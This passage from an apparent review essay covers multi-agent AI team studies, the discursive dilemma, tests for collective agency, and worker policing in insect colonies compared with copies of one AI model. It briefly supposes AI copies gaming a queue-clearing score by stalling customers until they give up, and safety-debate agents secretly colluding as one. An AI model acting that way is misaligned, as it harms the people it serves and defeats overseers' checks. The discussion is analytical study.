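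Teams also had less room to improve on tasks that a single agent already did well. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because the losses from coordination outweighed what the team could gain. Teams did badly on tasks that required many different software tools as well, since each member had only a small share of the budget for learning to use them.

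Having a coordinator check the agents' work helped to contain mistakes, though the headline figures exaggerate how much. Kim and colleagues report that teams of agents working independently amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for teams with a central coordinator. These figures are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures. Teams failed their tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

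Kim and colleagues used these patterns to build a formula that identified the best of the five arrangements in 87% of the cases held back for testing. The formula was much worse at predicting how well a system would perform, explaining only about 37% of the variation. Google Research's summary of the study, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, concludes that adding agents can greatly improve work that divides into parallel parts but can harm work whose steps must be done in order.

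The equal budgets make this a fair test of efficiency, but they leave out one of the main reasons to use a team. One agent can use only so much computation in a day, but an operator with money to spend can add more agents and give each its own budget, as with OpenAI's 10,000 agents. The more recent mathematics tests by Lattimer and colleagues, described in the previous section, fit the 45% rule quite well, since independent agents solved only 35% of the problems, which left plenty of room for teams to do better.

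### Two million agents on a social network

All of these teams had a shared task, but the more than two million AI agents on the social network Moltbook have none. They write posts and comment on each other's posts, but none of them has to read or answer anything. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) posted tasks there from accounts they had set up to look like those of ordinary members.

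The hardest tasks were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of academic problems. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%. On Moltbook, 0.19% of the questions received at least one comment with the correct answer, and the discussion as a whole reached the correct answer on 0.14%. These rates were low mainly because 98.4% of the posts received no comments.

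Only 35 questions received comments. The discussions produced the correct answer on 8.6% of these, while the two models working alone got 14.3% and 20.0%. Most of the comments were superficial or irrelevant to the problem. Li and colleagues also removed the comments that stated an answer and gave the rest to nine models as background reading. Three models did better on the 35 questions, five did worse and one did the same, which is about what we would expect if the comments were useless.

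Agents failed at the easier tasks for the same reason. Li and colleagues posted 103 school-level arithmetic problems and put the necessary facts in separate comments, so that an agent had to combine them. Agents ignored 93 of the problems. They attempted solutions in 12 comments on the other ten, and 11 were right. In a third test, an agent only had to read the last number in a thread and post the next one. Of 50 posts, 35 got no reply. The other 15 got 17 replies, only 6 of which continued the count correctly.

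Li and colleagues conclude that having large numbers of agents is not enough to produce collective intelligence. The result is convincing for Moltbook, where threads rarely went beyond one round of replies even on popular posts. But it shows little about how well two million agents could work together if someone organised them. A stranger who posted a hard exam question on a human social network might also get no answer. The arithmetic test suggests that the agents could combine information when they tried, and an operator can instruct its agents to take part.

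### Do more agents add speed or intelligence?

Naam argues that extra agents can solve many problems faster but add much less to intelligence, which he defines as the ability to solve harder problems. In the experiments he collected, the gains on hard problems shrink very quickly as the number of agents grows, and may stop. Studies that predict an intelligence explosion assume much larger gains. Naam compares the experimental and assumed gains for up to 100 agents, then extends both curves to a billion, where they differ by orders of magnitude.

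He also points to OpenAI's own research, where tokens used per researcher rose 124-fold but experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If tokens counted as extra researchers, the rule that raises the number of researchers to the power of 3/4 would predict a gain of about 37-fold. The comparison is partly unfair, because experiments also need chips, and better planning could make each experiment more valuable without increasing the count. Even so, the gap is so large that forecasts based on the rule look too optimistic about what more AI labour achieves by itself.

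Naam doesn't rule out larger gains. He would like more experimental data, and he notes that better ways to divide problems could change his conclusion. The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, wondered how much the argument matters while the underlying models are improving so quickly.

Speed and intelligence are also hard to separate in research. A single agent that would need a century of searching to solve a problem will not solve it in practice, but a team that can do the same search in four days will. Bostrom defines collective superintelligence by overall performance, so a large enough gain in speed across many fields would count towards it. Naam's argument is strongest for problems that require an idea the model would not have, however many times it tried.

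The sociologist James Evans and his colleagues are more hopeful about groups. In an essay in the journal Science, they argue that intelligence has always come from interaction between different points of view, that even a person's intelligence is partly collective, and that the next large advance in AI will come from social organisation. They expect to see this both in societies of agents that work with people and in what they call microsocieties inside reasoning models. If a single model already reasons by setting different perspectives against each other, comparing one agent with a team means comparing a small society with a larger one.

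The network scientist Petter Holme replied in a blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He doubts that we can infer what groups of agents will do from the success of human society, since groups also make people stupid. He cites the falling return on investment in science as evidence that collective intelligence doesn't reliably grow with group size. He suggests that humanity may have reached a point where groups make people more stupid as much as they make them smarter, in which case agents trained on our knowledge might not get much further either. Holme thinks nobody knows yet whether this is true, and that researchers should find out instead of arguing by analogy.

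Several of the experiments support Naam's view. Anthropic's agents weren't clearly more efficient at finding software flaws when they worked as a team. Teams of 2025 models did worse than single agents at the Minecraft tasks, where each step depended on the one before. Two million agents on Moltbook achieved less than one model working alone. Holme could also cite the hidden profiles as an example of collective stupidity, because agents that could easily have found the right answer settled on the wrong one after talking to each other.

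The financial tasks are better evidence for Evans, since centralised teams did much better there than single agents with the same budget. The mathematics results of Lattimer and colleagues are also better evidence, because the way agents worked together let them solve problems that independent agents usually failed. The jump from at most 36% to about 85% on hidden profiles suggests that agents can quickly get better at learning from each other as models improve. If they do, Naam's curves from older models will underestimate what later teams can do.

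The Navier–Stokes proof fits both views. Naam could attribute it to a stronger model and a century of searching done in four days, and Evans could attribute it to groups exchanging ideas. To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI would have to run the same model on the same problem with 10,000 agents that could not communicate.

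## When a group has goals of its own

A group can commit itself to a decision that most of its members oppose, even if every member reasons correctly and votes honestly. Some philosophers conclude that certain groups have beliefs and goals of their own, while others think that talk of a group's goals is shorthand for what individuals want and do. In 2026 three researchers proposed a test that avoids part of this dispute. They ask whether a model that treats the whole group as one agent correctly predicts the group's behavior.

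### The discursive dilemma

Suppose three AI agents have to decide whether a company should release a product. They all accept the same rule, which is to release it if it passed its tests and its benefits exceed its harms, and otherwise to hold it back.

| | Passed its tests? | Benefits exceed harms? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
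| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers break the rule even though each agent's answers follow it. Most of the agents think the product passed its tests, and most think its benefits exceed its harms, yet most oppose releasing it. This happens because different agents make up each majority. A and B think it passed the tests, and A and C think its benefits exceed its harms. Only A thinks both conditions are met, so B and C oppose the release.

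Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts. Two of three judges may find that a contract was valid, and two may find that the defendant's conduct would breach such a contract, but only one judge accepts both points and so holds the defendant liable. The philosophers List and Pettit (2002) showed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that the same problem can affect any group that has to answer connected questions. They called it the discursive dilemma.

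The questions can come up at different times. In one of their examples, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If the party has also ruled out borrowing, its earlier votes commit it to those cuts, but most members may never have wanted them. In that case, the party must either go back on a promise or pursue a goal that most members reject.

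### The impossibility theorem

Would a better voting rule solve the problem? List and Pettit proved that no rule can do so while meeting three conditions that majority voting meets:

- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of members' views, provided that each member's own views are rational.
- *Anonymity*: the rule treats members alike, so the result stays the same if two members swap all their views.
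- *Systematicity*: the rule treats questions alike. The group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and it depends on them in the same way for every question.

A set of views is rational here if it is complete (it includes each claim at issue or its negation), consistent (it never includes both) and deductively closed (it includes every claim at issue that follows from the others). By the theorem, no rule satisfying the three conditions always gives the group rational views. This applies to any group of two or more members who judge two independent claims and whether both are true.

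The three-agent example shows why. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the group accepts a claim depends only on how many agents accept it. Exactly two agents accept each of these claims: the product passed its tests, its benefits exceed its harms, and the company should not release it. The group must therefore accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, the first two imply that the company should release the product, which contradicts the third. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that the company should release the product, since it hasn't accepted the opposite. But that implies that the product passed its tests, which the group hasn't accepted.

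The proof extends to larger groups. For an odd number of members, we can add pairs in which one member answers yes to everything and the other answers no to everything, so support for the three claims stays equal. For an even number, half the members can favour release and half oppose it, so the group must accept both positions or neither. Requiring a two-thirds majority doesn't avoid the result, because the proof doesn't depend on a simple majority being enough.

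### How groups get round it

The agents' three majority answers contradict one another, so the group can hold a complete and consistent set of views only by going against the majority on at least one question.

Premise-based voting gives up systematicity. The agents vote only on the two conditions, and the rule determines the decision. The group then releases the product, although two of the three agents think it shouldn't. List and Pettit describe a case in which this procedure produces a decision that every member opposes. Three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do it if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition has two supporters, so premise-based voting commits them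 to it.

Another solution is to give some members more say, which violates anonymity. If the group adopts A's views, it releases the product against the wishes of B and C. If it adopts B's views, it holds the product back but concludes that the harms are at least as great as the benefits, which A and C reject. A milder version lets a chair decide only when the majorities conflict, but the chair still has to overrule a majority each time. A team of AI agents whose coordinator writes the final answer works in much the same way.

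Two other solutions respect majorities but don't always produce a decision. One relies on members' views being similar enough in structure. If the members can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes stands on one side of everyone who says no, the majority's answers match those of the member in the middle. The majority's answers are therefore consistent. Discussion might produce this pattern, but isn't guaranteed to.

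The other solution is to require more support for each answer. With k questions, the group accepts an answer only if more than (k − 1)/k of the members support it. Fewer than 1/k of the members then reject any one accepted answer, so even if different members reject each of the k answers, at least one member accepts them all. Since that member is consistent, the group is too. With three questions, an answer needs the support of more than two thirds of the members, so a group of three must be unanimous. The agents judging the product would reach no answer to any of their questions.

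### What makes a group an agent

The premise-based group decides on release by applying a rule to its own conclusions. Its recorded conclusions are a better guide to what it will do next than each member's answer about release. List and Pettit built an account of group agents on cases like this.

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) sets out three conditions for being an agent. An agent has states that represent how things are, which serve as beliefs, and states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as goals. It can also act on its surroundings to pursue its goals in line with its beliefs. For example, a person who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen goes there to get it. A review panel can meet the same conditions if it keeps a record of what it has found, has a purpose such as releasing only safe products, and has the power to release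 or withhold them.

Most collections of people don't meet these conditions. The pedestrians on a street are not a group agent, because treating them as one explains nothing about what they do. List also excludes workers who go on strike together and villagers who cooperate to provide something they all need. They act jointly and may share an intention, but he thinks the agency remains with the individuals. The members of a group agent can disagree deeply about its direction, as long as its overall behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of goals.

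List suggests regarding group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on social hardware. Brains, computers and organisations would then be three kinds of hardware that can support an agent. He acknowledges that the comparison is limited, because people are the parts of a human group agent but usually only design and operate an AI system. A team of AI agents combines features of both, since its members are electronic and its organisation is social. Genewein and colleagues think such teams could become group agents with beliefs and goals distinct from those of their members, either by design or as a result of trade between AI services.

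Whether a group is an agent affects whom we can hold responsible for what it does. List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the disaster. List argues that treating the company itself as responsible could have closed this gap, and that autonomous AI systems may leave similar gaps. Some philosophers reject this kind of responsibility. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes their view as holding that groups may have "aggregated" agency but never "conglomerated" agency.

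### Is it only shorthand?

The simplest objection is that "Microsoft intends to increase profits" just means that its managers, directors or shareholders intend this. List replies that economists and political scientists need to treat some groups as agents to explain what those groups do. Economists model firms as maximising profit, and scholars of the Cold War model the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. List argues that we have reason to believe in group agents if we can't explain behaviour without them, just as physicists have reason to believe in gravity because they can't explain how objects move without it. The conclusion is provisional, since a better theory might not need group agents.

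Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, thinks we already have no need to treat groups as agents. He accepts that majorities can contradict one another and that groups sometimes adopt views few members hold, but he argues that individuals still control the result in two ways.

Whoever chairs the group can change its decision without changing anyone's opinion, by choosing the questions and the procedure. In the product case, a chair who wants the product released can ask the agents to vote on the two conditions, and a chair who doesn't can ask them to vote on release.

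Members can also misreport their views. Suppose agent B knows the group will use premise-based voting. B believes the product passed its tests but wants to prevent its release, so B says it failed. Two of the three agents have now said it failed, so the group holds the product back. To explain this decision, we need to know what B wanted. In an earlier paper, Moen argued that such manoeuvres can also leave a group with false beliefs, which makes the group harder to predict by treating it as an agent. Here the group records that the product failed its tests, although two of its three members believe it passed.

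*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) makes a different criticism, arguing that List and Pettit's central inference is invalid. They start from the fact that a group must often believe what few of its members believe, and that its belief about one question may depend on the members' views about others. It does not follow that nobody could predict the group's beliefs from facts about its members. In the product case, anyone who knows how the three agents will vote on the two conditions, and that the group uses premise-based voting, can work out that it will release the product.

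In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, Pettit argues that group agents are real. He rejects the idea that they are fictions, whether figures of speech, stand-ins for the people who speak for a group, or devices that social scientists could do without. List grants that members' attitudes may fully determine a group's attitudes, but denies that the two are therefore the same. The group's view on release need not depend on its members' views on release.

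The critics are right about small groups with a known procedure, where the members' votes and the rule fully explain what the group decides. But when thousands of agents exchange millions of messages, nobody could trace every individual decision, and people may only be able to use a description of the group as a whole. Moen could accept this, because he agrees that group agency can be a useful fiction. His point about dishonest voting matters less for AI agents that report what they believe, but his point about procedure applies fully, because somebody has to design how they decide.

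Both sides can therefore agree that treating a group as an agent is sometimes useful, and the practical problem is to find out when it is.

### A test for collective agency

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, look only at behaviour. They start with a detailed model that represents every member and how each one chooses. They then look for a simpler model in which a single agent with a single goal takes the place of the group. The group counts as a collective agent if the simple model gives the right predictions, including when someone changes the circumstances. In outline, the requirement is

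translation of (detailed model after a change) = simple model after (translation of that change).

The changes are essential, because almost any fixed pattern of behaviour fits some goal. A stone, for example, could be described as maximising the time it spends lying still. Jørgensen and colleagues also point out that if every outcome satisfies a goal equally, anything counts as pursuing it. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy, or how it responds to what it observes, differs between at least two sets of circumstances.

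Their main example is a common design for AI systems that learn by trial and error, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The critic's goal is to predict accurately, so it does just as well by correctly predicting a small reward as a large one. The actor's goal is to choose the action with the highest predicted reward, whether or not the prediction is accurate. Neither has the goal of maximising the reward itself.

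Suppose such a system controls a delivery robot with two routes. The first route gets the robot there on time 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time. The system receives a reward after 90% of punctual deliveries and 10% of late ones. An accurate critic predicts these chances of a reward:

first route: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

second route: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

The actor chooses the first route. If the operator instead starts rewarding mostly late deliveries, the predictions swap and the actor switches to the second route. The system behaves as a single agent would if it wanted the reward. This is because an accurate prediction equals the expected reward, so the route with the highest prediction also has the highest expected reward.

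Earlier researchers had suggested treating the two parts as one agent but had not shown why this was legitimate. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that the single-agent model gives the same results as the detailed one however the rewards and the effects of the actions change. This explains why the whole system has an incentive to influence whether the delivery is late, even though neither part seems to have one on its own. The proof assumes that the critic predicts perfectly. With a poor critic, the system would act to gain rewards that don't exist.

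Two agents with the same goal can fail the test. Suppose each agent chooses 0 or 1. Each scores two points if both choose 1, one point if both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. If both are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both, so the simple model gives the wrong prediction. The pair passes if each agent assumes the other will adapt to its choice, because both then choose 1. A shared goal is therefore not enough to make a group a collective agent, and it isn't required either, since the actor and critic form one with different goals.

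### Ruling out a collective agent

A proof that a group can't have unintended goals would be useful to anyone worried about them. Jørgensen and colleagues offer a first result of this kind. Suppose each member's policy is fixed, meaning it stays the same even if someone changes how the rest of the system works. Then, given two conditions about the simple model, the group is at most a trivial agent.

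A thermostat, for example, has a policy of switching on the heater when the room is cold. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, making the room colder. It reacts to the temperature, but it doesn't change its policy when the policy stops working. A building with a thousand such thermostats can't change its policy either, because nothing in any of its parts would cause the change.

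First, the simple model must distinguish all the situations that the group's decision depends on. If it lumped cold and warm rooms together, the thermostats might seem to change their policy when only the weather had changed. Second, every change one can make in the simple model must correspond to some change in the detailed one.

The result probably doesn't cover most of the AI teams described so far, since agents that run on language models often change their plans when they learn that a method no longer works. Jørgensen and colleagues present it as an example of what a fuller theory might provide. They suggest one use in safety methods that have two AI systems argue against each other. These methods could fail if the debaters secretly worked as one agent, so it would be valuable to prove that the debaters can't do this.

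### How much do voting rules unify a group?

Real groups rarely match a single-agent model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how close different voting rules come. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and each citizen values the outcome as

aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is the country's own pollution and Q is the total for all five countries. The numbers a, b and d differ between citizens. The first term is the citizen's benefit from pollution, the second reduces that benefit as pollution rises, and the third is the harm from the total.

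The researchers then lowered the value that citizens placed on pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. They tried to predict each country's new pollution level by modeling each country as a single agent with a goal of the same mathematical form. They compared this model's errors with those of a baseline that ignored the change in citizens' preferences.

| Voting rule | How it works | Reduction in error |
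|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | Citizens report their preferences, payments make honesty pay, and the country picks the level with the highest total value | 95.0% |
| Median | The country adopts the middle vote | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | One citizen, drawn at random, decides | −9.3% |

The first rule unifies a country completely, and the formula shows why. Adding up the values of all the citizens gives

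(sum of a)q − (sum of b)q² − (sum of d)Q²,

which is the value formula of a single, larger citizen. The remaining 5% of error comes from the researchers' estimates, because they trained a neural network to work out how changes in citizens' preferences affect the country's goal. Median voting has no such guarantee, yet the single-agent model still predicted its results well.

Under a random dictator, the model does slightly worse than the baseline. Each dictator has perfectly consistent preferences, so the country acts coherently on any one occasion. But the next citizen drawn may want something different, so the country has no lasting goal for the model to learn. A team of AI agents would probably also lack a lasting goal if it chose a new coordinator at random for every decision and the coordinators wanted different things.

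These figures measure how well one model predicted one simulation, so 88.6% doesn't mean that a country with median voting is 88.6% of an agent. The simulated citizens' preferences also all had the same mathematical form, which makes it easier to describe a country as having preferences of that form. The researchers intended this as a proof of concept and have not yet applied the test to teams of language-model agents.

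### Traffic jams and group agents

A group can reliably produce an outcome without being an agent that pursues it. The same road may jam every weekday morning and make thousands of people late, but lateness is a group-level aim only in the sense that the group reliably produces it. If a shortcut opened, a single agent that wanted everyone to be late would ignore it, while the drivers would take it because they are trying to reach work. A goal of causing delay therefore doesn't predict how the traffic responds to changes.

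The test also helps with the earlier example of the AI copies. They are scored by how quickly complaints leave their queues, and they pass difficult cases around until the customers give up. Suppose the company forbids them to pass cases on. If customers stop giving up, the abandoned complaints were only a side effect of passing cases on. If the copies instead start demanding more and more documents until the customers give up, they have found another way to produce the same result.

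Even then, the copies may be pursuing abandoned complaints only as a means to another goal. The company could test this by keeping abandoned complaints in the queue, so that driving customers away no longer improves anyone's score. If the copies then start resolving complaints, their goal was empty queues. If each copy would do the same when working alone, its own goal explains its behaviour, and there is no need to attribute a goal to the group.

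If the abandoned complaints are a side effect of passing cases on, the company can solve the problem by banning transfers. If the copies are flexibly pursuing empty queues, they will respond to each ban by looking for another way to clear their queues, so the company has to change how it scores their work.

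## Shared interests in insect colonies and among copies of one AI

Members of a group have less reason to conflict when they gain from the same outcomes. Biologists can quantify these shared interests in ants, bees and wasps, because natural selection favours behaviour that spreads an animal's genes, and relatives share known proportions of their genes. Honeybee workers cooperate closely when their swarm chooses a home, yet they also eat one another's eggs. Copies of one AI model are more alike than any sisters, but they don't necessarily have the same aims.

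### Why a worker helps her mother

Most worker ants, bees and wasps spend their lives raising the queen's offspring and have few or none of their own. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained how such self-sacrifice could evolve. A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread if the relatives carry the gene too. Hamilton's rule states that selection favours helping when

rB > C,

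where C is the number of offspring the helper gives up and B is the number of extra offspring the relative gains. The relatedness r is the share of the helper's genes that the relative carries, on average, through common descent.

In these insects, a fertilised egg becomes a female, with genes from both parents, and an unfertilised egg becomes a male, with genes only from his mother. A male has a single set of genes and passes all of it to every daughter. Full sisters therefore share all the genes they got from their father, which are half of their total, and on average half of those they got from their mother, so their relatedness is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. A worker's brother has none of her father's genes, so her relatedness to him is only 0.25.

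If the queen raises equal numbers of sons and daughters, a worker's average relatedness to her siblings is 0.5, the same as to her own offspring. Bourke (2023) points out in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* that she should then help her mother whenever this produces even slightly more siblings than the offspring she could have had herself. If she could raise four offspring alone or help her mother raise five more, helping is better because 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 is greater than 4 × 0.5 = 2.

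### Why workers eat each other's eggs

Workers in most species cannot mate, but many can lay unfertilised eggs, which become males. The colony can raise only a limited number of males, and its members differ in how closely they are related to the queen's sons and to the workers' sons.

| Male | A worker's relatedness to him |
|---|---|
| Her own son | 0.5 |
| A full sister's son | 0.375 |
| The queen's son | 0.25 |
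| A half-sister's son | 0.125 |

Each worker would pass on the most genes if the colony raised her own sons. The queen is related by 0.5 to her sons and by 0.25 to her workers' sons, so she gains by stopping workers from reproducing. A worker's gain from stopping other workers depends on how many males the queen mated with.

Suppose she mated with M males who fathered equal numbers of workers. Any other worker is then a full sister with probability 1/M and otherwise a half-sister. The average relatedness between workers is

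0.75/M + 0.25(1 − 1/M) = 1/4 + 1/(2M).

A son carries half of his mother's genes, so a worker's average relatedness to the other workers' sons is half her average relatedness to those workers, or 1/8 + 1/(4M). When M is greater than 2, this is less than 1/4, her relatedness to the queen's sons.

| Males the queen mated with | Relatedness to other workers' sons | Relatedness to the queen's sons |
|---|---|---|
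| 1 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

When a queen mates with more than two males, a worker gains by removing other workers' eggs so that the colony raises the queen's sons instead. Biologists call this worker policing. Christopher Starr suggested in 1984 that selection should favour it, and Francis Ratnieks worked out the theory in 1988. In 1989, researchers found that honeybee workers, whose queens mate with about ten males, selectively kill eggs laid by other workers.

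Policing matters because family ties alone would leave many workers laying eggs. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculate how many. A worker who switches from working to laying gains some sons, but the colony loses her labour. As more workers lay, each gets a smaller share of the males and the lost labour becomes more costly, until switching no longer pays. In a large colony without policing, this happens when the share of workers laying eggs is

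(1 − r)/(1 + r),

where r is the average relatedness between workers. The formula gives 14% for a queen with one mate (r = 0.75) and 54% for one with ten (r = 0.3). In honeybee colonies that have lost their queen, where policing stops, about 40% of workers lay. In colonies with a queen, fewer than one in 1,000 do.

### How well does relatedness explain policing?

Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared nine species of wasp with the honeybee. Fewer workers had active ovaries in species that policed more effectively, with a correlation of −0.94. At one extreme, workers' eggs in the paper wasp *Polistes chinensis* were about 41% less likely to survive than the queen's, and 32% of workers had active ovaries. In honeybees, the figures were 98% and 0.07%.

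Higher relatedness went with more workers laying eggs in colonies with a queen, but with fewer doing so in queenless colonies of the same species. Both results fit the theory. Close kinship makes workers more restrained, but it also weakens their reason to police one another, and the second effect was stronger in colonies with a queen.

Researchers disagree more about whether relatedness also explains why workers police each other in some species and not in others. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (Hammond and Keller, 2004) examined 50 species of ants, bees and wasps and found no significant link between relatedness and the share of males that were workers' sons. In 43 of these species, workers were more closely related to each other's sons than to the queen's, so they had no genetic reason to prefer the queen's. Yet in 30 of the 43, workers produced less than 10% of the males.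 Hammond and Keller concluded that the harm egg-laying workers do to the colony matters more than relatedness. These workers spend less time gathering food, and together they may lay more eggs than the colony can raise.

Ratnieks and Wenseleers reply with a larger comparison, covering 90 species. Workers' sons made up 0.14% of adult males where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14% where they were more closely related to each other's. Ratnieks and Wenseleers accept that much of the variation remains unexplained. For example, European hornet queens usually mate once, but the workers police anyway.

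Comparing colonies within one species is a stronger test, since different species differ in many other ways. A study of the Saxon wasp in 2000 reported that workers policed only when their queen had mated more than once. Bonckaert, van Zweden and colleagues (2011), in *Colony stage and not facultative policing explains pattern of worker reproduction*, repeated the test in Denmark with 23 colonies, 11 of which still had a queen. They found no link between relatedness and the share of males that were workers' sons. That share depended instead on how far the nest had developed and which part of it the males grew up in. The workers' scents probably didn't contain enough information for them to tell how often the queen had mated. The earlier result may have been a coincidence, or the two populations may differ.

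*Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* (2010) also suggests that something other than relatedness influences whether workers destroy each other's eggs. Workers of the ant *Camponotus floridanus* left the eggs alone in young colonies and destroyed them in large ones, although relatedness stayed the same as the colonies grew.

The best evidence that policing can evolve for the good of the colony comes from the ant *Cerapachys biroi*. Its workers reproduce without mating and have an average relatedness of 0.99, so there is no family conflict for policing to settle. The whole colony normally lays eggs together for about 18 days, then stops for about 16 days to feed the larvae. Teseo, Kronauer and colleagues (2013), in *Enforcement of Reproductive Synchrony via Policing in a Clonal Ant*, watched 11 colonies for 13 months and saw workers drag certain nestmates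 out of the nest, pin them down and often kill them. About 85% of the attacks happened while the colony was feeding larvae. The victims had active ovaries when signals from the larvae had shut down everyone else's.

Genetic tests in eight colonies found no difference between victims and attackers, so the victims weren't members of a rival lineage. They had failed to respond to the signal, probably because of differences in how their genes were switched on or off. If many ants failed to respond, the colony's cycle would break down. Teseo and colleagues can't rule out that policing first evolved in an ancestor that did have family conflicts, but that would not explain why it persists now.

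Workers therefore have reason to police each other because of relatedness in some species and because disorder is harmful in others. Both reasons probably apply in many species.

### How groups become individuals

Our bodies are also groups. Our cells descend from organisms that once lived alone, and each cell contains structures descended from separate microbes. Biologists call it a "major evolutionary transition" when independent living things combine into a new individual. Bourke defines an individual as a stable, physically distinct thing whose parts depend on each other, work together to reproduce and have little conflict among themselves.

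The cells of a body achieve this most easily because they are clones. A skin cell leaves no descendants in the next generation, but the egg or sperm cells carry the same genes, so the skin cell loses nothing by giving up reproduction. Its relatedness to every other cell is 1, and selection doesn't favour one cell's interests over another's. Conflict appears later, as cells divide and mutate. A cancer cell carries mutations that its neighbours lack, and it harms them by multiplying. Bodies have evolved ways to find and destroy such cells, which Teseo and colleagues compare with the ants' executions.

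A colony is a family, so it has conflicts that a body lacks. A female larva, for example, may become a queen or a worker. If she becomes a queen, her offspring are related to her by 0.5. If she becomes a worker and a sister becomes a queen in her place, the sister's offspring are related to her by 0.375 at most. Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate that about 20% of larvae should choose to become queens if their mother mated once, and 56% if she mated ten times.

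Bees of the genus *Melipona* come close to this prediction. Their queens and workers grow up in identical sealed cells, so other bees can't control what a larva becomes, and up to 20% become queens. The colony needs only one or two a year, and workers kill the rest. Honeybee workers control how much each larva eats, and only about 0.01% become queens. Coercion thus prevents much waste in honeybee colonies, but it also encourages evasion. In one stingless bee species, some larvae develop into miniature queens inside worker cells. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill their mother, which ends her policing.

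Bourke argues that less conflict makes colonies more productive, which lets them grow. In a large colony, any one worker has little chance of replacing the queen, so she has less to gain from keeping the ability to do so. Selection can then favour workers who are physically specialised for helping and can no longer mate. Each change makes the next easier, and the colony becomes more like a single organism.

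The biologist Jacobus Boomsma disagrees about how this began. He argues that permanent worker castes evolved only in families whose founding parents stayed faithful for life. Workers were then equally related to siblings and offspring, so there was no conflict to suppress, and policing came later as a refinement. Bourke agrees that relatedness was equal but thinks this rules out conflict only over the decision to stay and help. A worker who replaced her mother would exchange siblings for offspring at no genetic loss, but her sisters would have to raise nieces and nephews instead of siblings. Conflict over who becomes the next queen could therefore have existed from the start, unless workers already could not both mate and stay in the nest.

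Even a harmonious colony isn't an individual in every respect. Its queen and workers each have their own genetic interests, and Bourke notes that the colony as a whole has no single quantity to maximise. A model that treated the colony as one agent might accurately predict where it will nest but not whose sons it will raise. According to *The geometry of evolutionary conflict* (Rautiala and Gardner, 2023), conflict over one trait can also make a group worse at things on which its members' interests agree.

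### Do copies of one AI share aims?

Two copies of a model have the same weights, just as two cells of a body have the same genes, but the copies won't necessarily cooperate as cells do. Cells cooperate because selection favours any behaviour that passes on their genes, whichever cell does the reproducing. A copy's weights don't depend on whether its task succeeds, and another copy's success doesn't automatically count as its own.

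Whether copies of one AI share an interest depends on what each copy's aim refers to. Two runners who both want to win a race have the same aim in words, but only one can win. Similarly, if each of a thousand copies wants its own task to succeed, they have a thousand different aims and will compete whenever they need the same computer, file or person's attention. If they all want the same state of the world, such as a hospital with accurate records, it doesn't matter to any of them which copy corrects an error.

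Suppose two copies share a fast simulator. If one gives up an hour on it, its own chance of finishing its task falls by 10 percentage points and the other's rises by 30. We can adapt Hamilton's rule to this choice by writing

wB > C,

where w is the weight a copy gives to the other's success compared with its own. A copy that cares only about its own task has w = 0 and keeps the hour. A copy that wants as many tasks finished as possible has w = 1 and gives it up, since the expected number of finished tasks rises by 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Both pairs of copies could run on identical weights, because instructions alone might make the difference. Copies working for different people may even have instructions that directly conflict.

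Shared aims would give AI copies a large practical advantage. Wei Dai argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that the cost of coordinating human employees limits how large a company can grow, and that copies all aligned to one person could remove much of this cost. A few organisations might then run far larger parts of the economy than any company does today. This advantage depends on the copies serving the same person, and it would be just as large if that person's goals were harmful.

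Even copies with the same aim would need some policing. The executed ants had the same genes as their nestmates but behaved differently, and a copy can similarly go wrong after misreading a message or losing track of its instructions. Other copies might notice this because they haven't made the same mistake, but they are much less likely to notice a fault they all share. A body likewise has difficulty detecting an inherited defect present in all its cells.

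### Shaped by training

The aims of insects and of AI models also have different origins. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that natural selection gave living things a drive to survive and reproduce, whereas language models get their goals from users' prompts and absorb human values from their training text. He concludes that they have no urge of their own to dominate others or compete for resources. If he is right, copies of a model lack the main cause of conflict in insect colonies. They also lack the main cause of cooperation in those colonies, because no kin selection has favoured models that help their copies.

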